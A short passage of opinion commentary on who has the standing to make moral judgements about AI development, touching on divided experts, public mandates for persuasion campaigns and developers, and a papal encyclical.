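But people who make the moral judgement depend on experts for the facts, and experts disagree widely about AI. A mistake could do harm. Public fear of nuclear power, for example, helped keep coal plants open, although coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity.

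The objection that these institutions lack a public mandate is weaker while they only try to persuade, because anyone can ignore them. Developers have no public mandate to build superintelligence either. The objection is stronger if famous signatories expect governments to adopt their proposals without a vote. In his encyclical, Pope Leo objects to letting a few people determine the morality of AI, and that principle applies to churches and scientists as much as to companies.
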